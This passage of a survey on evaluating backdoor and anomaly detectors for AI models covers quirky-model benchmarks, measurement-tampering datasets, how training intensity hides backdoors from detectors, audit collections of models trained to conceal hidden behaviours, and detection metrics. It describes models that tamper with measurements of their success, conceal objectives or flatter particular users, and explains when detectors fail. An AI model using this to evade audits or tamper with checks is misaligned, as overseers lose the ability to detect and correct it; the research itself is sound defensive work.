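The Mahalanobis results for individual question sets changed between the update and the paper. The update's 0.871 is the mean of nine AUROCs, each from scores combined across layers. For this detector on Mistral, the paper leaves the combined results blank and instead gives each set's average single-layer AUROC and its AUROC at layer 25. The single-layer average over the nine sets rose slightly, from 0.739 to 0.757, mainly because Population rose from 0.635 to 0.867. The team must therefore have rerun or recalculated at least part of the experiment, and the detector did not get worse at a typical layer.

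The most likely explanation is that the paper's average no longer uses scores combined across layers. On Hemisphere, the combined score in the update was 0.988, while the score for layer 25 alone is 0.796 in the paper. But the nine layer 25 results average 0.836, not 0.816. Leaving out one of the three sets with a perfect score at that layer would give 0.816, but the paper mentions no such omission, and the match may be a coincidence.

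The difference is large enough to change the ranking. Mahalanobis distance on activations was the best online detector in the update, but in the paper it ranks behind local outlier factor on activations, attribution and probe shift. Whether attribution beats activations therefore depends on which average the reader uses, and the published scores are not enough to reproduce the later one.

### Labels that flip between training and test

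In SciQ, over 99% of the easy questions in the trusted data have the answer "true", while over 99% of the hard test questions have the answer "false". In Population, the correct answer is always "true" for Alice's easy questions and never "true" for her hard ones. Johnston and colleagues kept both sets to see how detectors perform under a shift, but they describe this shift as extreme and unintended.

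The design of Population causes the flip. Each question is whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and smaller cities get higher difficulty scores. The easiest questions are therefore about large cities, where the answer is yes, and the hardest are about small ones, where it is no. Anyone who selects trusted data by difficulty would have this problem when the difficulty score also determines the answer.

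The flip can make an anomalous input look more normal than a normal one. For nearly every SciQ test question, the correct answer for Alice is "false", which is rare in the trusted data. When Bob disagrees with her, he therefore nearly always answers "true", the usual trusted answer. In EleutherAI's update, one probe-shift detector had an AUROC of 0.079 on SciQ questions where the two disagree, so it ranked Alice's prompts as more suspicious in about 92% of pairs. Where they agree, it scored 0.587. The detector was probably tracking the answer instead of the rule behind it.

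A flip does not always produce a low score. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 1.00 on Population. In plots of the layer 16 activations, Alice's and Bob's prompts are far apart in one direction, and easy and hard questions are apart in another. Of the two problematic sets, SciQ therefore lowers the detector's average and Population raises it. The average is 0.87 with both sets, 0.91 without SciQ, and 0.85 without Population. Evaluators could justify excluding either set, and the choice changes the average by more than the gap between many of the detectors.

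### Models that never learned the anomaly

Fine-tuning does not always produce the intended behaviour. EleutherAI left the Capitals and Authors sets out of its update because the models began to overfit before they learned to treat the two groups of names differently. Mallen and colleagues had already found in the original experiments that the faulty labels in both sets were hard for the models to learn.

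Whether a model counts as quirky depends on the test. Johnston and colleagues gave the model each question under both kinds of name. For each name, they measured how much better the model's answers fitted that character's labels than the other character's. Their quirkiness score is the average of the two differences. EleutherAI's second research update used the smaller difference instead. If a model favours Alice's labels by 3 units under her name and by 1 unit under Bob's, the differences are 3 and −1. The average is 1, which looks like success even though the model mostly ignores Bob's rule. The minimum is −1, which correctly counts as a failure.

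By the stricter measure, Llama 3.1 8B did not learn the quirk on SciQ, NLI or Hemisphere. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded combinations of model and question set where the quirk was missing, including Llama on SciQ and Hemisphere, but their results include both. The Mahalanobis detector's published average of 0.741 on Llama covers ten sets, including these three. Without them, the average is 0.857. Much of the apparent weakness of detection on Llama therefore comes from sets that had no anomaly to detect.

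Some of the gap between Llama and Mistral is real, because it also appears where Llama learned the quirk. On Population, for example, the detectors' average AUROC was only 0.494 for Llama, against 0.909 for Mistral, and the best detector scored 0.581, against 0.987. The quirk on Sentiment was also hard to detect in Llama, although Llama had clearly learned it. On the six sets in the table where Llama had learned the quirk, the Mahalanobis detector averages 0.95 with Mistral (using the update's scores) and 0.83 with Llama. EleutherAI called the results discouraging because a model could apparently develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods detecting it reliably. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

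Researchers who fine-tune their own models for a task can thus produce anomalies of different strengths under the same name. Descriptions of the suite also vary. *MechELK* (2026) evaluates a method on a "Quirky LM" benchmark of 1,200 factual questions, whose models give incorrect answers even though they encode the correct ones. Mallen and colleagues used up to 5,000 examples from each of twelve question sets, and gave Bob rules that sometimes produce the right answer. Results from the two versions should not appear on the same leaderboard.

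### Detectors that agree with each other

Johnston and colleagues tried a wide range of detectors, but many drew almost the same distinctions. Across question sets and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor, both computed on activations, had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.99 between Mahalanobis distance and a detector based on a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, most of them inactive, and the detector counts the active features that never appeared in the trusted data. Adding another activation-based detector to the comparison therefore provides little new information.

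The detectors may agree because they all depend on how far apart the two groups of prompts are inside the model. At a given layer, let μ_A and μ_B be the average activations for the Alice and Bob test prompts, and Σ the covariance matrix of all of them together. The class separation is

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ)

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance. If the averages are 3 units apart and the total variance is 100, S is 0.09. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was an exception: detectors failed on it even when the separation was high, perhaps because of the flipped labels.

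Tasks that are much too easy or much too hard don't help rank detectors. On the four arithmetic sets in the table, both Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor on Mistral's activations scored at least 0.99, so the other five sets decide almost the entire comparison. Mahalanobis distance leads by 0.871 to 0.846 in the update, and nearly two-thirds of that lead comes from Hemisphere alone. The evidence is therefore narrower than a reader might expect from nine datasets.

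Attribution methods were more distinctive, and one of them had a correlation of 0.60 with the activation-based Mahalanobis detector. EleutherAI had hoped that measuring the causes of an answer would reveal anomalies that activation-based detectors miss, and on NLI it did. In the first update, attribution with local outlier factor scored 0.93 there, compared with 0.57 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. However, EleutherAI reported in a LessWrong summary that none of these methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Combining attributions with activations did not help either. Using both in a single Mahalanobis detector gave 0.850, and averaging their separate scores gave 0.843.

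The summary links to code in a branch of cupbearer, a shared framework for such experiments. Shared code makes it easier to run many detectors on one task, but it doesn't ensure that the task is sound, since it would have run without errors on SciQ with its labels flipped.

### A task without a trigger word

If every anomaly in a suite comes from a name, the suite can reveal little about other anomalies. EleutherAI's first update included a small test on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Mahalanobis distance on activations detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist such attacks.

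*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) builds tasks around a different problem, in which an AI system might interfere with the measurements of its success instead of achieving the desired outcome. For example, a model might force unit tests to pass without solving the coding problem. The four datasets pair each text input with several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome that only the evaluator knows.

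| Dataset | Measurements | True outcome | AUROC for predicting whether all measurements are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | shine, hardness and a printed description | the diamond is still in the vault | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | an auditor's findings from three checks | the AI in the story reached its profit target | 0.91 |
| Text properties | three properties of a rewritten text | the original text met a given condition | 0.75 |
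| Function correctness | results of test cases | the program is correct | 0.80 |

The vault is a short Python program in which a robber and a protector take turns. The robber might replace the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and print "Diamond". All the measurements are then positive even though the diamond is gone, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements are positive and the diamond is there. In the trusted data, the measurements always match the truth. The detector has to separate real from fake positives in the untrusted data, and its score is the AUROC.

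This design avoids the problem that affected SciQ. Every real and fake positive has the same measured result, so a detector that only tracks the measurements can't tell them apart. There is also no single cue like Bob's name. The vault programs come from 29 easy and 76 hard templates, and only the hard ones can lead to tampering. Each of eight versions of the dataset leaves out a random quarter of the hard actions. As decoys, many of the AIs in the stories make their profit by hacking or forgery, so a plan that sounds criminal isn't necessarily tampering.

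Roger and colleagues also trained a classifier with the true labels to estimate the best score a detector could reach. It was almost perfect on the stories, so poor results there are due to the detectors. But it did badly on the function correctness dataset, where every technique also scored low. A low score there may only show that the model cannot distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

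The labels are less certain than those in the quirky suite. GPT-4 decided the true outcome for the stories and text properties. For function correctness, GPT-4 wrote many of the reference solutions, with an estimated error rate below 5%. By the formula at the start of the section, a 5% error rate in each class would limit a perfect detector to a score of 0.95.

No technique was best on every task. The one that Roger and colleagues call probing for evidence of tampering looks for signs that an input's measurements contradict each other. It was the best on the stories, though far from perfect. Simple baselines beat it on function correctness. The paper is inconsistent about the diamonds. According to the main text, the techniques did not come close to the classifier trained with true labels, but according to the summary table, four of them did.

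The share of tampered cases also changed how the methods ranked. When the diamond data had many fake positives relative to real ones, the best method was one that first erases from the activations information about whether all the measurements are positive. With fewer fake positives, other probes did as well or better. A fixed task therefore has to specify the share of tampered cases.

The suite's main limitation is its lack of realism, as Roger and colleagues acknowledge. Function correctness is the closest to a problem developers are likely to face, but its prompts include the test cases, and real inputs would not. The diamond dataset is the easiest to use and the least realistic. It is still a useful addition to the quirky models because a detector that works on both is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of either.

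### Warnings from general anomaly detection

Researchers studying other kinds of anomaly had found the same faults earlier. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular collections from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and others. The detector has to find the unusual stretch in a time series, which is a sequence of measurements such as hourly web traffic. They found that most of the individual series had at least one of four flaws: trivial anomalies that one line of standard code could find, wrong labels, an unrealistic number of anomalies, or a tendency for anomalies to come near the end. They concluded that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion, because solving a problem that one line of code can solve does not show that an elaborate method is any better.

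The UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, offered as a replacement for earlier benchmarks, has one anomaly in each series. *PaAno* (2026) describes limiting anomalies to a single appearance as one of the unrealistic assumptions in common benchmarks, and uses TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark with corrected labels and more realistic anomalies. Fixing one fault in a benchmark can evidently introduce another, so a replacement needs the same scrutiny as the original.

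*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the images used to test anomaly detectors are anomalous. If a classifier was trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a detector should flag photographs of anything outside those classes. Researchers usually test this on a few standard collections of "outside" images, but in some of these, more than half of the images contained objects from the 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement collection, NINCO, and checked every image in it for such objects.

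At 50% contamination, the formula gives a perfect detector an AUROC of 0.75. The ranking of detectors can also be wrong, because the contaminated images may differ from the normal ones in some irrelevant way, such as the website they came from. A detector that responds to the website would flag all the contaminated images and score higher than one that correctly recognises the familiar objects in them.

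### Checks before running a detector

Each fault above is detectable before anyone compares detectors, usually at little cost:

1. Measure the behaviour on the test inputs themselves. For a backdoor, this means the attack success rate. For a quirky model, it means the smaller of the two loss differences. Set the minimum in advance, and remove any task that falls below it from the averages as well as from the discussion.
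2. Train a classifier on the model's activations with the true labels. If it cannot separate the classes on new examples, a low score for an unsupervised detector is hard to interpret.
3. Read a random sample from each class and estimate the share of wrong labels. Then use the formula to find the highest score that a perfect detector could reach.
4. Compare the trusted data with the normal test data for answer balance, length and difficulty. If the answers are unbalanced, rebalance them or calculate AUROC separately for each answer.
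5. Fit a simple outlier detector to the trusted inputs without giving it any access to the model. If it scores well above 0.5 on the test inputs, their surface features may be enough to solve the task.
6. Build a control model that has seen the same cues but lacks the anomalous behaviour. Reserve it for every detector in the comparison, because a detector that separates the two classes there is responding to the cue.
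7. Calculate the class separation at several layers. Tasks where it is very low or very high can still show whether a detector works at all, but they should carry little weight in a ranking.

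## Why the same detector scores differently on different models

Even when a task passes all of these checks, a detector's score on one model may be a poor guide to its score on another. If two teams each plant a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, their models will have different weights despite sharing a dataset and an attack. Detectors work from those weights or from the behaviour the weights produce, so one detector can score differently on the two models, as many did on the Mistral and Llama versions of the quirky tasks.

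### How copies of the same backdoored model come to differ

Some of the differences are random. The seed, a number that starts the random number generator, determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples and usually which examples the attacker poisons. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that attack success often fluctuates widely when an attack on an image classifier is repeated with a new random choice of images to poison. The paper also tests choosing the images by how confidently a clean model classified them. The selection method clearly affected attack success at a poisoning rate of 1%, but mostly made little difference at 10%.

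The teams may also choose different settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), the number of passes through the data and the poisoning rate. These can determine whether a backdoor forms. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests a detector on adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a language model) trained with different numbers of poisoned examples. The detector tries 21 prefixes, including the real trigger, and records how often each one produces the attacker's behaviour. The highest rate was 0.02 with either zero or five poisoned examples, 0.28 with 15 and 0.53 with 20. The paper counts the low score at five examples as correct because the adapter had no working backdoor, but an evaluator who labelled models by their training data would count it as a miss.

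A detector's score can also depend on the models' initial weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base start with identical weights and often stay close together, while networks trained from scratch can have very different weights even when they behave alike. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the network's weights without changing its function. A detector that compares weights position by position would register this difference even though it is unrelated to backdoors, but a detector that uses only the average or maximum weight in each layer would not.

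### How training changes what detectors measure

Wu and colleagues list several internal signals that detectors use to find poisoned examples and triggered inputs, and training affects all of them. These signals are the distribution of activations, the path activations take through the network, their gradients, the training loss, and how stable a prediction is when the input or the model changes slightly.

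A simple model shows how much this can change a score. Suppose that a detector's scores for normal and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, with averages δ standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(δ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A gap of one standard deviation gives an AUROC of 0.76, two gives 0.92 and three gives 0.98. If one team trains its model for longer and this widens the gap from one to two, the same detector goes from mediocre to good.

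More training on poisoned data does not always help the detector. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes a detector that looks for stretches of text to which a language model gives unusually high probability. With the same number of passes through the data, a higher poisoning rate raised both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. The paper tentatively suggests that a model trained on few poisoned examples learns neither the normal task nor the backdoor well, so it has low confidence in its ordinary answers and rarely causes a false alarm. It suggests that more poisoned examples make the model more confident on both the normal task and the backdoor.

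Other detectors need a clean model for comparison, which can also make their scores vary. *BackFlush* (2026) gives the suspect model examples of a new, artificial backdoor and measures its initial loss, meaning how badly it fits them at first. If the loss is much lower than a clean model's, the suspect probably already has a backdoor. But two clean models could have different initial losses because their developers trained them for different lengths of time or on different data.

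Raising the poisoning rate can also make some defences less effective and others more effective. Wu and colleagues found that attacks usually succeeded more often at higher rates against defences that filter the training data. Against defences that fine-tune the model on clean images, attack success first rose and then fell sharply. In one case, the model poisoned at 5% already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning probably changed it little. The model poisoned at 10% classified only 92% correctly, which left more to correct, and fine-tuning weakened its backdoor far more. This may help explain why the ranking of defences on CIFAR-100 changed with the poisoning rate.

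### An experiment on training intensity

The clearest evidence about detectors comes from Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They kept the dataset, trigger and base model fixed and varied how intensively they trained the model on the poisoned data. They compared their default, a moderate level typical of existing benchmarks, with lighter training that stopped once the backdoor worked and with much heavier training.

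The models classified short texts, either as positive or negative film reviews (a dataset called SST-2) or as hateful or harmless forum posts (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure. Yan and colleagues tested three detectors that judge whole models:

- PICCOLO and DBS search for a piece of text that makes the model misclassify clean inputs, and flag the model if they find an effective one. PICCOLO searches for whole words, and DBS for tokens, the units into which a language model divides text.
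- Meta Classifier calculates five statistics for the weights in each layer, including the average and the maximum. A second model, fitted to 100 clean and backdoored examples, uses them to judge new models.

Both lighter and heavier training made detection harder in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector on RoBERTa-Base, the main language model in the study. In one case on HSOL, Meta Classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The table gives results for two other base models, using HSOL and the sentence trigger.

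| Base model | Training | DBS | PICCOLO | Meta Classifier | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Base | default | 55% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| ELECTRA-Base | lighter | 17% | 22% | 0% | 96% |
| ELECTRA-Base | heavier | 48% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-Large | default | 44% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-Large | lighter | 21% | 37% | 89% | 92% |
| RoBERTa-Large | heavier | 47% | 57% | 0% | 100% |

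With default training, Meta Classifier is the worst of the three detectors on ELECTRA-Base and the best on RoBERTa-Large. With heavier training on RoBERTa-Large, it is the worst again. A paper that used only one row of this table could recommend either PICCOLO or Meta Classifier depending on the row, even though the dataset and trigger are the same.

These drops occurred even though the backdoors worked. On RoBERTa-Base, average attack success was at least 74% for every combination of dataset, trigger and training level, and clean accuracy varied by at most two points between levels. Heavier training usually raised attack success to 100%, but it often made the backdoor harder to find. A detector can therefore score very differently on two models with the same attack success rate.

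Yan and colleagues examined one case to see why the searches fail. Methods like PICCOLO and DBS start from arbitrary text and repeatedly change it to lower the loss. After heavier training, only the exact trigger worked, so the loss on near misses gave almost no guidance for the search. After lighter training, the loss did guide the search, but it was about 5.0 at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 after default training, so a detector could find the trigger and still reject it as too weak.

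Heavier training moved the models' weight statistics far from those of the models used to fit Meta Classifier. According to the paper, lighter training shifts them only slightly and so often has little effect on this detector. That explanation fits RoBERTa-Large but not ELECTRA-Base or the generative model Llama 3.2 1B. With lighter training, accuracy on ELECTRA-Base fell from 35% to 0%. On Llama, Meta Classifier detected 77% of backdoored models after default training, 17% after lighter training and 7% after heavier training. Perhaps lighter training leaves the weights too close to a clean model's for the classifier to tell them apart.

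In one exception, DBS found the rare-word trigger on HSOL at every training level, probably because a single unusual word is easy to reconstruct. The study covers only text classification and models of up to a billion parameters, and Meta Classifier was the only detector it tested on Llama. It suggests fitting Meta Classifier to a wider range of training levels but does not test this, so the detector's failures may be due as much to the models used to fit it as to the method itself.

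### Sharing a checkpoint, a population or a recipe

Researchers who want to test detectors on "the same model" can share three different things. The simplest is a checkpoint, which is one saved set of trained weights. Everyone who runs the same code on it with the same inputs should get nearly the same score, so a discrepancy suggests that the detector or the evaluation differs. Checkpoints are therefore ideal for replicating a published number. But a checkpoint is only one model, and a developer can keep adjusting a detector's layer or threshold until the detector works on that model and perhaps on no other.

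Testing a detector on a population, a collection of many clean and backdoored checkpoints, allows error bars that reflect differences between models. Repeated runs on one checkpoint cannot provide these. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), for example, uses pools of clean and poisoned image classifiers trained at several levels of robustness, and examines statistical significance and the effect of pool size.

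The main danger with a population of models is that the clean and backdoored ones may also differ in some incidental detail of training. If the organisers trained every clean model for five passes through the data and every backdoored one for ten, a detector could get a perfect score by measuring how far the weights had moved. This is the same kind of shortcut as the names Alice and Bob, but it is harder to notice because it is in the weights and nobody can find it by reading the test data.

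A recipe is the code, data and settings for training new models. It takes little storage and lets researchers change one factor at a time, as Yan and colleagues did with training intensity. However, a new run may produce a weaker backdoor or none at all. *BackdoorBench* offers code and downloadable checkpoints, with the poisoned data for each checkpoint. A researcher can reproduce a published result on the original checkpoint, then use the code to test whether it holds for newly trained models.

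### Why clean models belong in the test

The detection rates in the table above, like the earlier counts for Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, leave out false alarms on clean models. Yan and colleagues did report false alarms for 140 models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. DBS flagged 69% of the backdoored models in that set and 17% of the clean ones. It also flagged 17% of the lightly trained backdoored ELECTRA-Base models. If its false-positive rate on ELECTRA-Base is similar, it does no better on those models than flagging at random.

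A useful clean model should have the same base model, ordinary training data, settings and length of training as the backdoored one, so that only the backdoor differs. The clean set should also include a variety of seeds and settings, because some clean models have trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted (TrojAI's "natural" trojans). *ToxScreen* largely matches its clean models to its backdoored ones by including, for every configuration, a control model trained on the same data without the poisoned examples.

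Even with this control, a detector may have a shortcut. One of the backdoors in *ToxScreen* makes a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present, so the backdoored model has trained on harmful answers and the control has not. Some of the poisoned models also became easier to jailbreak with prompts that didn't contain the trigger. *ToxScreen* treats this as a useful warning sign, but careless fine-tuning might produce the same weakness in a model with no backdoor. A second control, trained on harmful answers that aren't tied to a trigger, would help distinguish the effects of the backdoor from those of the harmful training data.

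### How many models are enough

Suppose that a detector judges 18 of 20 models correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, but another 20 models of the same kind would probably give a different figure. The simplest 95% interval is 0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), which runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. For a proportion p out of n models, with z = 1.96, its limits are

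[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, this gives about 70% to 97%. The true accuracy could plausibly be mediocre or excellent.

| Models judged correctly | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

The uncertainty is even greater when false positives and false negatives are measured separately. If 10 of the 20 models are clean and both mistakes are false positives, the false-positive rate is 20%, with an interval from 6% to 51%. Showing that a false-positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models, even if the detector flags none of them. If the true rate were 1%, the detector would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging none of the 300.

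Comparing two detectors on the same models is more efficient, because only the models they disagree on matter. Suppose a second detector gets 16 of the 20 right, and the first gets those 16 and two more right. If the detectors were equally good, two disagreements would go the same way half the time, so this result is no evidence of a difference. Six disagreements would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. It may take a hundred or more models for two detectors that are both right on most of them to disagree six times.

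All these calculations assume that the models are independent. But 20 models might consist of four groups of five, with the same base model and trigger within each group. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 models provide only as much information as about seven independent ones (20 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). The interval for 90% accuracy then widens to roughly 52% to 99%. Adding models with new bases and triggers therefore narrows the interval more than adding seeds.

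Some effects are large enough to show up in small samples. Yan and colleagues report rounded results for Llama, and the smallest equal groups that could produce them contain 30 models each, with 23, 5 and 2 detected. The 95% intervals for the first two groups would be 59% to 88% and 7% to 34%, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Ranking detectors whose scores differ by only a few points takes far more models. Yan and colleagues estimate that a benchmark for backdoor detection needs hundreds of clean and poisoned checkpoints for training and testing, and they chose the smallest Llama 3.2 model partly to limit the storage and computing required.

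### Recent collections of language models

Researchers have begun to release populations of language models large enough for such comparisons. *ToxScreen*, from July 2026, has about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their backdoors make them comply with harmful requests, write negative answers, label harmful prompts as safe, or disparage a particular person. The triggers include a single word, a phrase, a writing style and the mention of a person. Poisoning rates are 1%, 5% and 10%, with most models at 10%.

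*ToxScreen* used the collection to compare four ways of recovering a trigger. Three methods that optimise a prompt step by step never found the planted trigger. A simple search that tried about 24,000 candidates and ranked them by attack success found it wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the real trigger had been added to the candidates, which a defender could not do.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, along with variants of a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B. Some behaviours depend on a cue, much as a backdoor does. For instance, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Others, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary conversations. The team taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one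 of two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues used the collection to compare 13 sets of tools for an AI agent that questions a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2% on the hardest. The best tool overall, which generates varied passages for the model to continue, succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest version. On the hardest, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers warn that a benchmark whose models are all trained in one way could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models. This agrees with Yan and colleagues' finding, although the task and models are very different.

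The agent ran 16 times on each of the 56 models, or 896 times per tool, but these runs cover only 14 behaviours and are far from independent. The researchers also refined their tools on 12 of the models, and the published averages appear to include those 12. Every model has a hidden behaviour, so the results can't provide a false-alarm rate.

Before these collections, researchers often had to reuse a single model. As Sheshadri and colleagues recount, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to conceal an objective, and three of four human teams discovered the objective. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later tested automated auditors on the same model. Using the same model made the human and automated audits easier to compare, but researchers could not tell from it how well either would work on other models.

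Another limitation of the *AuditBench* models, and probably of most such collections, is that their developers planted each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's internal representations. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave more diffuse traces and could be much harder to detect.

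## Which metric, and at what false-alarm rate

Changing the metric can reverse the ranking of two detectors, even on the same task and models. AUROC averages over every threshold, so detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold a user would choose.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Detector A scores 80% of anomalies above every normal case and ranks the other 20% at random. An anomaly from the first group always outranks a normal case, and one from the second group does so half the time, so the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Detector B mixes the anomalies evenly into the top 20% of normal cases. Each anomaly outranks the other 80% of normal cases and, on average, half of the top 20%, so the AUROC is also 0.90.

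At a false-positive rate of f, A's true-positive rate is 0.8 + 0.2f. B's is 5f until it reaches 100% at f = 0.2. The table compares the two on several measures.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Anomalies caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 80% | 5% |
| Anomalies caught at a 20% false-positive rate | 84% | 100% |
| Normal cases cleared when missing 1% of anomalies | 5% | 80% |
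| Area under the precision-recall curve, half of cases anomalous | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| The same, 1 case in 100 anomalous | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| The same, 1 case in 10,000 anomalous | 0.80 | 0.0005 |

A is better than B up to a false-positive rate of about 17%, and worse above it. A company that checks each input to a running model would want A, because it can't block a fifth of its ordinary traffic. Someone filtering a large training set might prefer B. At a threshold that discards 20% of the clean examples, B would remove all the poison, while A would leave 16% of it.

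Researchers have found the same problem in membership inference, where an attacker scores examples to guess which were in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple attack that treats a low loss as a sign of membership. The attack was right 60% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Of the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. The attack's accuracy came from recognising non-members, since its guesses were all correct for the 1% of examples with the highest loss.

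*ImpMIA* (2025) reports a closer match to A and B. Its own method and the GradNorm baseline both had an AUROC of about 0.81 on CIFAR-10, but GradNorm failed at low false-positive rates. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate when false alarms are harmful, and the share of negatives cleared at a low miss rate when misses are harmful, as in cleaning a dataset.

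### False alarms when anomalies are rare

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and that a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A million inputs contain 100 anomalies, of which it catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. This share is the detector's precision. If π is the share of inputs that are anomalous, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate,

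precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

On a test set where half the inputs are anomalous, the same detector has a precision of 98.9%. For half its alarms to be correct at the real rate of anomalies, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, less than a hundredth of its actual rate. Accuracy hides the problem, because when anomalies are that rare, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) warns that accuracy and AUROC can fail to reflect how reliable positive predictions are.

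A detector with a precision of 0.9% might still be useful if a slower, more accurate check follows, because anomalies are about 90 times as common among the flagged inputs as in the whole stream. It would be unusable if a human had to investigate every alarm.

### Precision-recall area, fixed false-positive rates and log loss

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, another name for the true-positive rate, as the threshold moves. The area under the curve, often written AUPRC, shows how precise the alarms remain as the detector finds more anomalies. AUPRC depends on how common anomalies are, so detector B's AUPRC falls from 0.83 to 0.0005 in the table although its ranking is the same throughout. AUPRC figures from test sets with different shares of anomalies are therefore not comparable, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues preferred true- and false-positive rates.

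*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that AUPRC is not generally better than AUROC for rare anomalies, although many researchers recommend it. The paper shows that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more frequent. In a test that pooled inputs from several backdoored models, a detector could probably raise its AUPRC more by improving on the heavily attacked models than on the others.

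The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the easiest measure to interpret, since it gives the share of anomalies caught at a set false-alarm rate. But it can depend on very few normal inputs. With 1,000 normal inputs, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows one false alarm, so the two or three highest-scoring normal inputs determine the result. *LeakBoost* (2026) supplements it with partial AUROC, the area under the low false-positive part of the curve, on the grounds that this is more stable. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve so that readers can choose their own false-positive rate, and using logarithmic axes to enlarge the low false-positive region.

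None of these measures checks whether a score means what it appears to mean. If a detector outputs a probability p that each case is anomalous, and y is 1 for anomalies and 0 for normal cases, its log loss over n cases is

−(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A lower log loss is better. Suppose that half the cases are anomalous, and that a detector gives each case a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 of being anomalous and is right on 90% of each class. Its log loss is 0.325. If it gave 0.999 and 0.001 instead, with the same mistakes, its AUROC would still be 0.90, but its log loss would rise to 0.692, about the same as the 0.693 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. Log loss is useful when someone will act on the probabilities, for example by weighing them against the cost of retraining a model. If a detector has poor log loss but good AUROC, rescaling its scores may be enough to fix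 it.

| Measure | What it shows | Changes with the share of anomalies? |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | how often an anomaly outranks a normal case | no |
| AUPRC | how precise alarms are, averaged over levels of recall | yes |
| True-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate | how many anomalies the detector catches within a false-alarm budget | no |
| Log loss | how accurate the stated probabilities are | yes |

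### Detecting a backdoor and removing one

Abad and colleagues found no standard set of metrics in the backdoor literature. Some papers report attack success rate and clean accuracy, others report detection measures such as AUROC, and a few use their own measures, such as an "anomaly index". Attack success rate and clean accuracy describe how a model behaves after a defence has run, whereas detection measures describe how well scores separate two groups of cases. Results of one kind can't be converted into the other, so readers can't rank an attack success rate of 5% against an AUROC of 0.95.

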